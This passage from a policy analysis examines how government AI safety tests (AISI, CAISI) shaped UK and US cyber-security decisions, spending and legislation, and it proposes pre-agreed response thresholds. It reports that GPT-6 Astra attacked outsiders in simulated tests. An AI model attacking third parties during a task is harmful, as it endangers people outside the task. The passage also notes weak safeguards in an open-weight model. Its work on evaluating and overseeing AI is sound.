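AISI's part in these judgements is hard to isolate. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* lists its sources as classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources, together with expert input from government and other partners. AISI's work would fit under several of these headings, but the paper does not give the weight of each, so readers cannot tell whether a surprising result on a cyber range would change the forecast much.

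At least one judgement in the annual review goes beyond anything AISI has tested. The NCSC believes the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their networks, can monitor them and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. Six weeks earlier Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, had argued that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. Both may be right, since defenders could have the better position but be slower to use it.

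### Spending and law

Ministers' clearest spending decisions came in November. Martin reports that the NCSC is to get a £70 million centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities across the country's infrastructure and economy. The first phase of Cyber Shield, the planned network of defensive AI agents, will get another £60 million. The report appeared on 3 November, a week before AISI began testing GPT-6.2 Astra, so that test did not prompt the spending.

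The earlier tests probably contributed indirectly to the decision to spend £130 million. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre began its account of the trial on departments' own code by citing AISI's results for models such as Mythos and GPT-5.5. That trial and Project DROMOS then found hundreds of weaknesses in government systems and code, and the NCSC's new centre is meant to extend this kind of search to the rest of the economy. AISI's scores probably gave officials a reason to try the models, and the weaknesses they found gave them a much stronger reason to spend the money. No published document explains the decision this way, but the dates fit, and officials would understandably find weaknesses in their own systems more persuasive than a score on a cyber range.

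Neither Britain nor the United States has a clear case of a state test leading to a statute. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would strengthen protections for services such as hospitals and energy, was already going through Parliament when Kendall and Jarvis wrote their letter. They could use AISI's results to argue that the bill was urgent, but the results did not cause it. The government's autumn budget included a plan to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by insecure products. The NCSC had been asking for stronger commercial incentives since 2025, so this idea also predates the 2026 tests. A consultation can take months and may end without a bill.

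### Findings that changed little

Some findings had no effect on a decision because the tester could not make anyone act. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though AISI had found that it attacked outsiders in simulations. A regulator might also have allowed the release, but it could have required OpenAI to build in the clearer instructions that almost eliminated such attacks. AISI could only report the problem and hope that OpenAI and its customers would act on it.

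American testers had even less influence over Chinese open-weight models. By the time CAISI reported on GLM-5.2's weak safeguards, anyone could already download the model, so Z.ai could not have withdrawn it. The report was still useful to companies choosing a model, but it could not stop criminals from using GLM-5.2.

The people who receive a warning may also lack the money or staff to act on it. Seven months after the ministers' letter, the NCSC found that attackers using AI were still getting in through long-known weaknesses. Richard Horne, its chief executive, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", meaning that organisations save money by running old systems and putting off upgrades. A finance director who has postponed an upgrade for five years already knows that the system is vulnerable. Another test result may add some urgency, but a legal duty, a grant or a higher insurance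 premium would probably do more.

Careful wording can also make a finding hard to use. The NCSC wrote in December that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of British company networks. This would be true whether the proportion were 2% or 60%, but a bank might reasonably do nothing extra at 2% and hire a night-time security team at 60%. The NCSC could not honestly have given a number, because AISI has tested only one hardened network and nobody has measured how models perform against real companies. It made up for this by telling organisations exactly what to do, which is more useful to most of them than an estimate with a very wide range.

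In the United States, it is often impossible to tell whether a finding changed anything. The White House asked OpenAI to limit one of its models to government-approved users, a stronger step than any taken in Britain. Officials have published neither the test results nor the rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether the request was based on alarming results, OpenAI's own report or politics.

Governments could make the effect of tests easier to see by deciding in advance how to respond to each result. Before the next range opens, for example, the NCSC and AISI could agree that if a model takes over the range in at least half of its runs while a security team is responding, the NCSC will warn operators of critical infrastructure within three days and ministers will decide on emergency funding within a month. Officials could still depart from the plan, but they would have to explain why. AISI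 could also use the agreed threshold to work out how many runs it needs. If the threshold is 50% and a model succeeds in nine of 12 runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 43% to 95%, so AISI should keep testing before anyone treats the threshold as clearly passed.
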